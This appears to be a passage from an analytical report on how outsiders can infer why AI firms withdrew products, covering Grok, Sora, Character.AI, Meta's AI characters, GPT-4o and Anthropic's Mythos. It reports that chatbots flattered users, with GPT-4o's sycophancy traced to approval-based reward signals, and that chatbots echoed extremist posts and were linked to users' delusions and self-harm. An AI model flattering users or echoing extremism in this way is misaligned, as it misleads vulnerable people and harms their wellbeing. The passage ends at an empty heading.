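In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI took down posts and reversed recent changes to the prompt. The public record on GitHub showed that xAI had added an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims a couple of days before the posts, and deleted it on 8 July. Outsiders could therefore confirm, without relying on any statement, that xAI had changed Grok's instructions shortly before the posts and had then reversed at least one of the changes.

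xAI's full explanation went further. It blamed an update to code outside the language model, live for 16 hours, which had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. The published prompts could not confirm that part, because the code was not among them. They also could not show how much of the behaviour came from the deleted instruction. To find out, a tester with access to the same model could have run the same posts through it with and without that line and compared the rates of extremist replies. Even that test would have depended on the published text being the one Grok was actually using. xAI chooses what to upload, and an employee who can bypass the company's review can presumably also change the live prompt without updating the public copy.

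## Insider accounts, court documents and company filings

Tests and app code can show what a company changed, but to learn why, outsiders need accounts or documents from the people who made the decision. Some of this evidence reaches the public through reporters, courts and company filings, but usually late and after someone with a stake in the matter has chosen what to release.

### What each kind of source can show

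Employees who talk to reporters anonymously can reveal an argument that the company left out of its announcement, as in the Wall Street Journal's account of why OpenAI retired GPT-4o. But most employees see only part of a decision. Windows Central's *OpenAI shock as firm shuts down popular Sora AI video generation app* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still posting guidelines for its video app Sora the day before it announced the app's closure, so whoever posted them probably didn't know it was closing. Former employees with a grievance may best remember the arguments they lost. A company can also plan a leak by having an executive give reporters an explanation anonymously, so that nobody has to defend it by name.

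Internal messages released in a lawsuit are harder to dismiss because the people who wrote them seldom expected outsiders to read them, but each side's lawyers pick the messages that help their case. An engineer's warning proves the engineer was worried, but not that whoever made the decision read it. Companies can also withhold confidential legal advice, so the frankest discussion of a dangerous product may stay secret if it took place with lawyers.

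Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, but not if they give a true answer that misleads. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer had once had a personal account, but he replied only that his company had once had one, which was true. The Supreme Court held that this was not perjury. Readers of a transcript should therefore check whether the witness answered the question that was asked.

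Public companies must describe their main risks, and their lawyers write these warnings broadly. A sentence such as "our AI may produce harmful content" can appear every year whether or not the product has hurt anyone. A change in wording, such as from "could lead to lawsuits" to "has led to lawsuits", is more informative. Lawyers have reason to make that change because describing a past event as only a possibility can mislead investors.

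A post-mortem is a company's published account of what went wrong. It often includes times and technical details that outsiders can partly check, as they could with Grok's instructions. But the company writes it after seeing how the public reacted, and may describe a faulty update at length without explaining why nobody stopped it.

### Grading an account

Four questions help an outsider decide how much an account is worth:

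- **Closeness.** Did the source take part in the decision, hear about it from someone who did, or work it out from the result?
- **Date.** Does the account come from before the decision, or from after the company had a reason to defend it?
- **Independence.** Would the source have given the same account without having heard anyone else's?
- **Interest.** What does the source gain if people believe it?

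Closeness and interest can go into the likelihood ratio. Suppose an employee tells a reporter that a company dropped a feature because it was hurting people. Let r be the chance that the employee knows the real reason, and q the chance that an employee who doesn't know would make the same claim anyway. If employees who know always tell the truth, then

likelihood ratio = [r + (1 − r)·q] ÷ [(1 − r)·q].

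The values below are invented, and the last column starts from a 20% chance that harm was a reason.

| Employee | r | q | Ratio | New chance that harm was a reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked elsewhere in the company | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Worked on the feature | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 52% |
| Worked on it and left after a dispute | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 40% |
| Attended the meeting where the company decided | 0.8 | 0.3 | 14 | 78% |

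A grievance weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless. If two employees had both worked on the feature and learned the reason separately, the chance would rise to about 82%. If one had heard it from the other, the chance would stay at 52%. Readers can't tell which happened when a newspaper cites only "two people familiar with the matter".

Being close to the decision doesn't make the source of a planned leak reliable, because that person may know the real reason and want to hide it. The date of a message can help, since one written before the company had chosen its public explanation is unlikely to have been written to support it.

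### OpenAI closes Sora and shelves its adult mode

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its app for making and sharing short AI videos, and the Sora API. Later that week it confirmed to the Financial Times that it had "indefinitely" shelved a planned adult mode, which would have let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults. Nobody outside OpenAI had used the adult mode, so shelving it was a cancellation rather than a withdrawal.

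A spokesperson explained Sora's closure with the words "As we focus and compute demand grows", quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). There is good evidence that Sora was expensive. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that making users' videos cost $15 million a day, or about $5.5 billion a year. It also quotes an executive who called the service "currently completely unsustainable". Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The cost had probably fallen too, but OpenAI was also less likely to earn it back.

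The closure was also part of a wider reorganisation. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reports that OpenAI gave up its plans for video inside ChatGPT, changed its executives' roles and announced new funding at about the same time. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to focus on business customers and coding before a possible share listing.

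Sora had caused harm, or at least a risk of it. The Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes complaints about realistic fake videos and sexual or otherwise unwanted images of people who had not consented. But when videos of public figures caused an outcry, OpenAI restricted those videos and kept the app. None of the people quoted in these reports, named or anonymous, cited fake videos as a reason for the closure. Checking videos costs money, so harm may have added a little to the expense, but the commercial reasons look sufficient without it.

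The adult mode is different because OpenAI itself cited a possible harm. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, the company wanted long-term research on erotic chats and users' attachment to AI, and thought there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". It also wanted to drop "side quests" and focus on core products such as coding assistants.

Engadget's opening sentence can give the impression that OpenAI also confirmed the part played by worried staff and investors. The rest of the article attributes those worries to other people:

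| Decision | Claim | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sora | OpenAI needed focus and computing power | OpenAI spokesperson |
| Sora | The service cost $15 million a day | Forbes, as an estimate |
| Sora | Rival video models were better | Unnamed industry sources |
| Adult mode | Too little was known about the effects | OpenAI |
| Adult mode | OpenAI wanted to focus on core products | OpenAI |
| Adult mode | Engineers struggled to remove illegal content | Two unnamed people |
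| Adult mode | Investors were worried, partly by Grok's fake nudes | Unnamed sources |
| Adult mode | Chatbots should not replace human relationships | A senior employee who left over the issue |
| Adult mode | Age checks were wrong more than 10% of the time | Press reports; OpenAI called the rate normal for the industry |

OpenAI's reply about age checks is useful because the company defended the error rate without disputing it. The departing employee's views are evidence that the dispute was serious, since people rarely give up a senior job over a minor disagreement, but someone who has left may not know what finally decided the matter. The Wall Street Journal had also reported objections from members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being, who can say what they told the company but not how much it influenced the decision.

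The dates favour the safety explanation. OpenAI had promised the adult mode for December 2025 and then delayed it while debating whether to release it at all, so doubts about the feature came before the March drive for focus. Computing cost also explains less here, because text is far cheaper to generate than video. Most likely, unresolved risks had stalled the adult mode and the new strategy gave OpenAI an occasion to drop it. If so, risk of harm was a real reason, though OpenAI's private records could still show that the new strategy alone would have been enough to end it.

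Disney's account of Sora shows why a source's independence matters. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. When the deal ended, it said it respected OpenAI's decision to "shift its priorities elsewhere". That statement may not be independent evidence for the commercial explanation, because Disney may have been repeating what OpenAI had told it. Disney also said it wanted to keep working with AI platforms.

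### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as cartoon heroes and invented therapists. On 29 October 2025 it announced that by 25 November it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with the chatbots. Until then it would limit these users' chat time, starting at two hours a day.

The company was facing several lawsuits. Megan Garcia had sued in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and more parents had sued six weeks before the announcement. In testimony that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published in September, a parent described a son who developed paranoia and panic attacks and cut himself after months of talking to the chatbots. Such testimony gives a firsthand account of the alleged harm but little evidence of why the company made its decision.

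Character.AI gave different audiences slightly different explanations for banning teenagers from talking to its chatbots. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company partly cited regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter. Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, denied to Mashable that the ban was a response to specific safety concerns, and called it "the right thing to do" given the open questions about long-term effects. He told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits and that Garcia's case dated from before he took over. He also cited research suggesting that talking to chatbots over long periods could be unhealthy.

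Anand himself attributed the ban to a risk of harm, so it had a safety-relevant cause even if everything he said was true. The dispute is about which harm, and how much the lawsuits mattered. His point about Garcia's case is weak because the case was still pending, and the newest suits came after he had become chief executive. His denial about specific concerns is also hard to take literally. In the same Mashable article, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI* (2025), a spokesperson said the company had reviewed a child safety group's report in which testers posed as minors. The spokesperson said the company had found that some of the conversations broke its rules and had adjusted its filters.

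Anand had a legal reason to speak in general terms. US courts usually don't let injured people use a later safety measure to prove that a product was defective, but they may admit what an executive said about the measure. Saying "We don't yet know the long-term effects" is therefore much safer legally than saying "we stopped because children were getting hurt".

The lawsuits probably mattered even if Anand never considered them. Several states began investigating Character.AI because of the 2024 wrongful death suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If regulators' questions helped bring about the ban, and the death prompted some of those questions, then the death indirectly contributed to the ban.

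Commercial motives are a weaker explanation for Character.AI's decision to take chat away from teenagers. Anand had already told CNN (2025) in July 2025 that the platform's future was interactive AI entertainment. That plan weakens any inference from timing, but the company could have added videos and games without removing teenagers' access to chat. Anand told TIME he would accept losing some users, although the company described young people as the core of its audience.

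The company's bankruptcy in October 2026 allowed outsiders to check another explanation, that the ban was meant to save money. According to court papers reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly subscription income never exceeded $2.8 million. About a tenth of US accounts created by March 2025 had a declared age under 18. If those users accounted for a tenth of the computing, cutting them off completely would have saved about $1 million a month, minus lost advertising. That is small beside the company's losses, which still ran at $8–9 million a month in 2026. The reported list of savings in the new chief executive's declaration includes cheaper processors, ready-made models and staff cuts but not the ban, even though a company in bankruptcy has good reason to show creditors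 how it economised.

The same declaration is strong in one respect, because its author, Colin Adams, swore to its accuracy, and weak in another, because he came from the firm advising Character.AI on the bankruptcy and was not its chief executive when it announced the ban. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) quotes figures from the declaration and notes that the company spent "several months" restricting under-18s before ending their access. The company had originally promised to finish in less than a month, so the sworn account may correct the public timetable, unless Adams was also counting later work on age checks.

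| Evidence on the ban | Closeness to the decision | Date | Independence | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anand's interviews | High | Same day and the following weeks | None from the company | Avoid admissions while suits were pending |
| Parent's testimony | None | Six weeks before | High | Hold the company responsible |
| Adams's declaration | Low | A year after | Low | Win the court's approval for a sale |
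| States' court notice | Low, except on their own talks with the company | A year after | High | Impose conditions on a buyer |

According to the states' notice, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), states had been negotiating with the company over safety and privacy terms and "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. No public statement had mentioned these negotiations, and the reported parts of the notice don't establish when they began. If the talks began before October 2025, Character.AI may have offered the ban to head off stricter terms, but later talks can't have been a reason for it.

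States also had an interest in describing the ban as inadequate. They called it voluntary and pointed out that a buyer could reverse it. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued in January 2026, had already objected that minors could still use other features, including interactive stories. Anand's own statements support the point that the ban might not be permanent. He told Mashable that user complaints would not change the decision, but told TIME that chat for minors would return once the technology was good enough.

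Press summaries can leave out part of a developer's explanation, as happened with Stanford's Alpaca and with Character.AI's bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* attributes the company's failure to high development costs. In its court application, the company also blamed possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Its own announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), likewise cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

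### Meta pauses its AI characters for teenagers

On 23 January 2026 Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters in the coming weeks, "until the updated experience is ready". The Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) reports that this included people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that Meta said it was not abandoning the idea and was building characters for teenagers that would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies.

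A company can build a new version of a feature without switching off the old one, so this explanation accounts for the new characters but not for why Meta removed the old ones first. Meta had promised in October to let parents block the characters from early 2026. Perhaps those controls weren't ready, or Meta no longer thought they were enough. The planned limits on what the characters can discuss are a better clue, because they match an earlier scandal. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta said the passages were a mistake. Teenagers also kept the general AI assistant, which suggests that Meta thought the problem was the characters rather than chatbots in general.

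The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) notes that Meta announced the pause a week before it was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' harms to children. A separate case, brought by the state of New Mexico, was due for trial in February, and internal messages from it were reported at about the same time as the pause. According to Particle News' *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, the state used the messages to argue that Mark Zuckerberg had favoured looser limits on the chatbots and had at first opposed parental controls. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages, and Meta called the selection misleading.

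The messages are therefore second-hand evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted, and they concern how Meta set up the characters. If accurate, they show that people at Meta were arguing about protection for minors long before January, which would make the pause a change of policy rather than the next step in a plan. They can't show why Meta changed its policy. Lawyers normally finish collecting documents before a trial starts, so messages about the pause itself would probably emerge only in a later case.

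Meta may have acted to protect teenagers, to look better in front of a jury, or both. Either way, a risk of harm was very probably an actual reason, as it was for Meta's image tool. Meta implied this in its public explanation by promising age-appropriate replies, but it did not mention the trials.

### Why the evidence comes late, or never

Most withdrawals never lead to a lawsuit. Somebody has to suffer a serious injury, connect it to the product and find a lawyer willing to take the case. If a company removes a feature before anyone sues, there may never be a court file. Some chatbot companies have begun changing their practices to prepare for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Fear of liability for harm may be the main reason for such a change, but outsiders would have no court documents to show it.

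Even a lawsuit may reveal little. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) reports that the first group of family cases against Character.AI ended in January 2026 with confidential settlements and no admission of liability. Such settlements often require the families' lawyers to return or destroy the documents they obtained. The bankruptcy put more of the company's finances on record, but it made further disclosure from private suits less likely, because a bankruptcy filing normally halts them under US law.

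Cases brought by states are more likely to produce public documents, because officials can gain from showing their evidence and don't need a private payment. But these cases are still slow. *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare* (Ortutay, 2024) reported that New Mexico's case was already producing documents about children's safety on Instagram in January 2024. The messages about AI characters drew attention two years later, and only because Meta was already in court over its older products. A smaller company whose staff had the same disagreements might never have had to reveal them.

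Employees could fill some of these gaps, but the law mostly protects those who go to officials. California's SB 53 covers certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. It does not cover an engineer who tells a reporter that a chatbot was making teenagers ill. Contracts can also silence employees. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024, departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. An absence of insider accounts from that period is therefore very weak evidence that insiders had nothing to report.

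## The three withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for a long time, three times in ten months. In April 2025 it rolled back an update and admitted it was faulty. In August it removed the model altogether, then returned it to paying customers within days. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT, citing low use and better successors. People complained about similar behaviour throughout, but OpenAI gave that behaviour as the reason only for the April rollback.

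### April 2025: an admitted fault

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Altman wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon found that ChatGPT now praised almost anything, including a plan for a "soggy cereal cafe". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

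OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a much fuller account. During training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

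An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63 if approval counts for 10% of the total, but loses by 0.75 to 0.65 if approval counts for half. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than a third.

OpenAI's usual tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test had liked it. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction. It later described this as "the wrong call".

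OpenAI's first account, in April, left out both the testers and the decision to go ahead. Someone who read only that account would have thought a training mistake had slipped through unnoticed. OpenAI also described the danger more seriously in the second account. In April it had written that sycophancy could be unsettling and "cause distress", but in May it listed risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. The additions don't contradict the first account, but they include the details most embarrassing for OpenAI.

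Employees later gave an account that is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both accounts can be true if the team discussed the problem in the channel but never recorded it as a test result. Even so, readers of OpenAI's account would have underestimated how specific the warning was.

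It is also unclear how much safety concerns drove the rollback. OpenAI decided on it over a weekend when users were mostly mocking the model's absurd flattery, and wrote only that the model's behaviour "wasn't meeting our expectations". It went back just one version, to an update from late March, although Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. If OpenAI had mainly been worried about vulnerable users, it would probably have gone back further.

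OpenAI may not have understood the danger yet, since it was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. In March, before the faulty update, a Californian teenager named Adam Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide. He took his own life in April, and his parents sued in August. The rollback removed the most obvious flattery, but the model was still sycophantic.

### August 2025: removal and return

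On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the replacement for GPT-4o and several other models, which it removed from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that OpenAI also described GPT-5 as less sycophantic. As with the GPT-5 router, though, an improvement in the replacement is not necessarily why the company removed the original.

Many users protested that they had lost a companion or a tool they relied on. Within days Altman conceded that abruptly withdrawing models people relied on for their work had been "a mistake", in a post quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*. OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for subscribers paying at least $20 a month. Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used the model when deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY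 versions*).

News organisations had already reported on users who developed delusions while talking to ChatGPT, so OpenAI had a safety reason to remove GPT-4o. But it removed other models the same day that had drawn few such complaints, and a wish to offer one product instead of many explains that better. OpenAI's quick reversal shows that the protest mattered more to it than its reasons for the removal, whatever they were. It doesn't prove that OpenAI thought GPT-4o was safe. Limiting the model to subscribers reduced the number of people exposed to it, but whether people can pay has little to do with whether they are vulnerable.

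Altman spoke more directly about harm that autumn. In October he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health issues, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. Later that month, in a livestream where viewers asked mostly about GPT-4o, he said the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised that paying adults would keep access to it, at least for the time being.

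OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to keep people attached to ChatGPT. Employees credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley told staff the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. Keeping a popular model could have helped meet that goal.

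### The announcement of 29 January 2026

On 29 January OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. Two versions of GPT-5 were due to be retired the same day. OpenAI gave two reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. OpenAI did not give harm as a reason in the post.

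Some customers kept access for longer. According to an OpenAI help page, businesses and schools could use GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Developers could still use it through the API, where OpenAI announced "no changes at this time". That presumably excluded a change already scheduled for February, when VentureBeat had reported that API access to chatgpt-4o-latest, the version tuned for conversation, would end. VentureBeat suggested cost as a likely explanation, because GPT-5.1 could do more at a similar or lower price.

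GPT-4o's continued availability through the API is only weak evidence that harm was not a reason for the retirement, because a model that writes code or sorts documents for a business has few chances to encourage a lonely user's delusions. But Quiroz-Gutierrez found that some users were already rebuilding their companions through the API, so the retirement did not remove the risk altogether.

### How 0.1% can be accurate and incomplete

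In January 2026, most ChatGPT users could not choose GPT-4o because it was available only to paying customers, who had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. Until August 2025, it had been the default.

The daily share depends on three quantities:

share choosing the model = share with access × share of those who prefer it × share of those who select it that day.

Suppose 5% of users pay, 4% of paying users prefer GPT-4o, and half of that 4% select it on a given day. Daily use is then 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1% of all users. If everyone had access, shared the same preferences and could stay on their preferred model automatically, the figure would be as high as 4%, 40 times as large. These inputs are invented, and 4% is probably too high for free users, because some people presumably subscribed to keep GPT-4o. But OpenAI controlled much of the usage figure, because it decided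 who had access and how easy the model was to select.

OpenAI had thus chosen usage as the test for retiring GPT-4o and then kept the model available to few people. Low usage could still have been the real reason for the retirement. Many people surely preferred the newer models, and OpenAI may have limited access more for financial reasons than to lower the usage figure. The share of paying customers who chose GPT-4o would have been more informative, published alongside the same figure for the other models retired that day.

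A small percentage can also be a lot of people. Using an estimate of 100 million daily users, Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the number at about 100,000. The same percentage of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 would be 800,000. OpenAI had treated a smaller share as serious when it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The people who still chose GPT-4o may also have been at more risk than the average user. They had kept paying for it and selecting it from a menu when newer models were available, so many were probably strongly attached to it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied attachment to ChatGPT by surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, on average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may be a result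 of distress as well as a cause, but in either case, the fact that few people used GPT-4o does not mean that it did little harm.

### What an outsider could have concluded that day

The public already had reasons to suspect that harm to users contributed to the retirement. Altman had said in October that GPT-4o was harming some users. Since September OpenAI had been sending some conversations with distressed users to another model, even when the user had picked GPT-4o. Several families had sued over suicides. Dupré (2026) connected the retirement to these lawsuits in her report on the announcement, before anyone had described OpenAI's internal discussions.

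A court hearing on whether to handle the cases together was due on 30 January, the day after the announcement. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because the court also received notice of four more cases that month, on the 2nd, 26th and 29th. Many other dates in January would therefore also have been close to some step in the litigation.

On the other hand, OpenAI had said five months earlier that usage would be the test, and it was also retiring models with no similar record of harm. The retirement would also have cost it little. If 100,000 people paying $20 a month had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $2 million a month, a small sum for a company of its size.

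The table gives invented probabilities for this evidence. The lawsuits, the press reports and Altman's remark count as one clue because they largely concern the same harms.

| Known on 29 January | Chance if harm was a reason | Chance if it wasn't | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public record of serious harm linked to this model | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Usage test announced in advance, and other models retired too | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
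| No mention of harm as a reason | 80% | 100% | 0.8 |

The combined ratio of 2.4 raises the chance that harm was a reason from 20%, the same starting point as for What People Suggest, to about 38%. The result would be 23% if the first ratio were 3, and 55% if it were 12. A careful outsider could therefore have called harm a serious possibility that day, but not an established reason.

Some of the coverage left out much of this evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, "it comes down to usage". It mentioned the model's people-pleasing style and the August protest, but not the lawsuits.

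### What the Wall Street Journal added

Shortly before the retirement, The Wall Street Journal published a different explanation, in an article that To Vima republished. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because its potential for harmful outcomes was hard to contain, and that they preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

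These sources had heard about the decision but may not have taken part in it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they knew the real reasons, and a 30% chance that they would have blamed harm if they didn't know them. Their account is then six times as likely if harm was a reason as if it wasn't, which raises the probability that harm was a reason from 38% to about 78%. Starting instead from the low and high estimates for 29 January gives 64% and 88%.

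A planned leak seems unlikely, because OpenAI was defending itself against families who said it had sold a dangerous product, and a report that its own officials found the harm hard to contain could only help the families. The article also discloses that the Journal's owner has a content-licensing deal with OpenAI, which gives the newspaper no obvious reason to exaggerate.

The report also helps explain why OpenAI retired the model instead of repairing it. If the safeguards it had added weren't working well enough, removal was the obvious next step. This is consistent with OpenAI's public explanation that "these improvements are now in place". After the August protest, OpenAI needed warmer successors before it could withdraw GPT-4o again, so the explanation may be true even if the improvements were only part of a plan to move people off a harmful model.

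But "in part" leaves room for doubt. Harm was an actual reason only if OpenAI would otherwise have kept GPT-4o for longer, or for more people. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 the same day without any comparable scandal, so it might have retired GPT-4o then anyway. But GPT-4o had far more devoted users, and OpenAI had already reversed itself once to please them. Without the harm, it would have had good reason to leave the model in its submenu for a few more months. Harm was therefore probably a reason for the timing, though this is less certain than the claim that officials discussed the harm.

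### OpenAI's answer and the users' objections

OpenAI told the Journal that the cases in the lawsuits were "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it kept training ChatGPT to recognise distress. The statement neither confirms nor denies what the newspaper's sources said about the retirement. When Fortune asked for comment, a spokesperson pointed only to the January post. OpenAI also said it had consulted its council on well-being about users attached to its models.

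Many of those users thought OpenAI was taking away something that helped them. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one that demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him manage chronic pain. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, feared that losing GPT-4o could lead some people to suicide. Others compared the criticism of the model to old fears about violent video games.

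Their objection has some force, because a withdrawal can itself do harm. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend, and that socially isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising with a friendly chatbot. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, whereas Platformer had argued in August that companies should give at least several months' notice before removing a model, unless there was a risk of catastrophic harm.

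Neither personal stories nor the evidence against GPT-4o can show whether it helped more people than it hurt. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in the world's most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would probably account for most such cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

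Direct comparisons are better evidence. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, although it could still miss harmful patterns in long conversations. This supports OpenAI's reported view that safer alternatives existed, but it doesn't show how many people the retirement protected or hurt.

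### What the courts have added

Press reports differ from the court record on the number of lawsuits. The Journal and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) both give 13. The judge's written decision of 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lists 12 and leaves out another case because the court had no evidence that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.

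OpenAI supported handling the cases together, while Raine's father and another plaintiff opposed it. The decision grouped the cases because they raised similar questions, and paused them until a judge could take over. It did not find that GPT-4o had harmed anyone. The *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several of the plaintiffs, describes all the cases as arising from GPT-4o.

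In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October eight more states sued, and lawyers filed another four private suits in San Francisco. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent.

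No internal record of the decision to retire GPT-4o appears to have become public through these cases. To win, the states must show what OpenAI promised and what its products did, which doesn't require proving why it withdrew GPT-4o. But what OpenAI knew about the danger is also in dispute, so lawyers have reason to ask for notes of the meetings that the Journal's sources described. Those notes could show whether officials considered keeping GPT-4o longer and, if so, whether they changed their minds because of harm.

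## When safety is the stated reason

OpenAI retired GPT-4o without giving harm as a reason. A company can also do the reverse, calling a delay or restriction a safety measure when other considerations mattered as much. A company short of processors may be unable to serve a popular new model to everyone, and citing caution sounds better than admitting the shortage. If its model has fallen behind a rival's, a delay attributed to safety gives it time to catch up. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. And if officials have pressed the company to hold a product back, it may prefer to present the decision as its own.

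A company sincerely worried about safety and one using safety as a pretext would limit the same model to the same customers and give the same explanation. A company might also delay a release because it both worries about harm and wants to wait for cheaper processors, when neither reason would be enough alone. A statement that mentions only safety would then be true but incomplete.

Anthropic's Mythos shows how hard it is to separate safety from other motives. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but, because of its hacking skills, gave it only to selected partners who could use it to strengthen their defences. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn attributes the timing to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

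Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see such statements as scaremongering for marketing. Others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos widely. *The Day After Mythos* doubts both theories, but notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he invested cautiously in computing because he did not want to risk the firm.

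The June release fits the safety explanation slightly better, because Fable 5 came with safeguards against the misuse Anthropic had warned about. A company that was only short of processors could have released the original once it had more. But in April, Anthropic could have been both short of processors and worried about hackers. The decision to release needs the same scrutiny, since it came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, according to Fortune.

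### What makes a safety explanation credible

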